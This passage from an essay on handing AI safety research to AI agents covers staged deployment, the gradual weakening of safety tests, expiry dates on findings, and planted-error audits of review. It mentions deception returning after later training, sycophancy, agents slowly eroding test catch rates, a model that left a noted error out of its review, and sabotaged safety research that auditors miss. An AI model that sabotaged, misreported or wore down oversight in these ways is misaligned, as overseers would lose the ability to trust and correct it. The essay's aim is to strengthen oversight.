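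Chen and colleagues also point out that this approach misses failures that have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked for days. Safety could then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get. The researchers didn't test whether their gains survive extensive later training on other tasks, and in the filter example later training brought the deception back.

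In a 2025 essay, AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer compares delegation with the human oversight it would replace. Clymer imagines agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day while a person approves the results. Someone who spent eight hours a day on this and six minutes on each task would see 80 of them, or 0.8%. Clymer considers such a person a rubber stamp. Human overseers also make mistakes and leak secrets, so replacing them could improve safety if the agents were more capable and more trustworthy.

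To test capability, Clymer suggests removing a year of AI safety research from a model's training data and asking the model to rediscover the results. Trust is harder to establish, because developers would need evidence that agents behave in real work as they do in tests and will keep doing so as the work gets harder. Clymer hopes that agents could take on harder tasks in small steps and correct any bad behavior along the way, like a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a small push, but does not know whether the comparison holds. The agents' failures must also be no more correlated than those of the people they replace. Copies of one model would probably not meet this condition, since one persuasive bad idea could spread through all of them.

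Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* likewise predicts that developers will find it harder and harder to avoid deferring to AI. It advises them to defer to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires.

Neither case fully answers Bowkis and colleagues. The tests that would establish trust in Clymer's agents are themselves a safety assessment and involve the same fuzzy judgments. If human oversight is also failing, that is as much a reason to slow down as to delegate. Carlsmith concedes that developers can try again after a failed training run, whereas a flawed safety case (the argument that a system is safe enough to use) may leave no second chance. He also accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence.

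His best reply is that a laboratory may need few new concepts to build its first trustworthy research agents, which could then help with the rest. Waiting is also dangerous, because if AI speeds up capabilities research while safety research depends on a small number of people, those people will run out of time.

The disagreement therefore concerns a small part of the work. On either view, a laboratory can delegate the filter's code, training runs and statistics, because people can check them and correct mistakes. Delegating the judgment of what the resulting model may do next is much riskier. Bowkis and colleagues have the stronger case on that point, because a mistake in that judgment can remove the chance to correct it.

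Staged deployment makes some of these judgments correctable. A laboratory can give a model to 1% of its users, or let it run only small experiments, and expand its role as evidence comes in. This works well for faults that appear early and often, as GPT-4o's sycophancy did. But if a fault appears once in a million conversations, a trial with 100,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of showing it. After a full release, with 100 million conversations a day, it would appear about 100 times a day. A small trial also can't show how a model would behave with much more responsibility.

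### Deterioration in small steps

A laboratory that avoids every large irreversible decision can still gradually lose control of its research. When Christiano defined low-stakes settings, he warned that they can be very risky. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. He argued that even this world can get worse piece by piece if people can't understand what an AI is doing. Limiting the stakes of each decision doesn't prevent this, because retraining can't correct a loss that nobody recognizes.

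Suppose a laboratory's safety tests catch 90% of a standard set of dangerous behaviors. Over several years, agents make 1,000 changes to the tests. Each change looks sensible but lowers the catch rate by a thousandth of its current value. By the end, the tests catch 33%. The first change lowers the rate only from 90% to 89.91%. The laboratory would have to run the old and new versions on separate samples of about 1.75 million cases each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

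The total decline is much easier to detect. A few dozen cases would be enough to distinguish 90% from 33%, if the laboratory still has the original tests. So it should compare the current version with one from years ago as well as with last week's.

This works only for qualities that someone thought to measure at the start. People's understanding of the research may decline without any score showing it. Bowkis and colleagues expect safety assessments to look familiar at first and then drift towards concepts and structures that people don't know. Reviewers might understand a little less of each assessment than of the one before, yet still approve them all. Once a year, the laboratory could ask them to explain, without an agent's help, why they believe the current model is safe. If they can't, it should not delegate any more of the work until they can.

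### Using findings in stages

The laboratory could make some use of the 4% result without relying on it everywhere. It could apply the filter to one medium-sized model for internal use and train another on unfiltered data for comparison. It could also keep one of the two other deception projects open until the filtered model has finished all its later training. This would have exposed the blank answers when users, or staff acting as users, complained about them. It would require a second training run and a project that may turn out to be unnecessary.

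Each conclusion should also have a record of what it depends on and when it stops being valid. For the filter, the record might look like this.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The filter lowers the rate of deceptive answers from 12% to 4% |
| Tested on | Two small models and 500 prompts |
| Assumptions | The script marks answers correctly, and small models predict large ones |
| Decisions that rely on it | The production run, and the closing of two projects |
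| Expires | After six months, or when later training changes how the model answers |
| How to renew it | New prompts, with a person reading the answers |

After the expiry date, nobody may cite the conclusion in support of a new decision until someone retests it. The retest should use a different method where possible, because rerunning the old test could reproduce the same mistake. If a laboratory has 10,000 findings in force and each expires after six months, it needs 20,000 retests a year. At SAI's median price for reproducing a paper, that would cost about $178 million a year. Retesting only the 200 findings behind current decisions would cost about $3.6 million a year.

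An expiry date on a finding has little effect on a decision the laboratory has already carried out. The production model keeps running after the finding behind it has lapsed, unless the expiry also forces a review of the model. If no experiment can safely test the finding, people have to examine the argument for it again before the laboratory renews it, preferably people who didn't approve it the first time.

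Listing the assumptions helps with the problem of the ten papers. Staff can remove one assumption and every result that depends on it, then see whether the safety assessment still holds. Bowkis and colleagues suggest doing this numerically with Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams that record how the probability of one claim depends on others. The check can't cover assumptions that nobody has noticed.

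The volume of research also makes it hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of work into a few new studies that people can check thoroughly. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original work. More accurate predictions would give the condensed version a higher score. However, the score measures agreement with the original conclusions, so a condensed version that preserves a mistake shared across the original work would also score well.

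### Planting errors in a body of research

A laboratory can test its whole review process by having one team hide errors in a collection of research while another team looks for them. Bowkis and colleagues propose that both teams use agents, and that the laboratory record which kinds of error the second team misses. Carlsmith suggests a similar test for conceptual work, in which reviewers look for subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments that they can't find unaided. The laboratory could then measure whether AI help improves the reviewers' judgment.

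Most existing tests use single papers with planted errors. *FLAWS* (2025) has 713 examples, each a paper with an inserted error that undermines one of its main claims. GPT 5, the best model tested, located 39.1% of the errors when it could name ten candidates for each. In *ProReviewer* (2026), a small model found 27% of the logical errors planted in 115 papers, one per paper. In some failures, the model had noted the error in its working log but left it out of the final review, so reviewers should be able to see the log too. Today's leading models would probably do better on both tests.

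A good exercise also includes research without planted errors, since a team that objects to everything will find every error. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and ran twelve review systems on both the altered papers and clean copies, which they used to measure false alarms. They varied the type and severity of the errors, so a laboratory can see which kinds of error a reviewer misses as well as how many.

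For safety assessments, the laboratory should plant errors that affect more than one paper. It could prepare ten papers with correct data and calculations that all depend on the same false assumption, then ask the second team for an overall probability. A team that reports 0.024% has missed the problem, even if it has checked every calculation. The exercise should use a copy of the research collection that working agents can't read. Otherwise the planted errors could get into their notes and summaries, and the laboratory would have to track down false findings it had created.

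Such exercises, like other tests with planted faults, measure honest error better than sabotage. People also struggle to recognize sabotage in research. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, human auditors did not reliably do better than chance at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones.

Even for honest errors, the organizers can plant only mistakes they have thought of. Physicists of the 1870s could have hidden wrong calculations in one another's papers and found most of them, but none would have planted the aether as an error, because they believed it existed.
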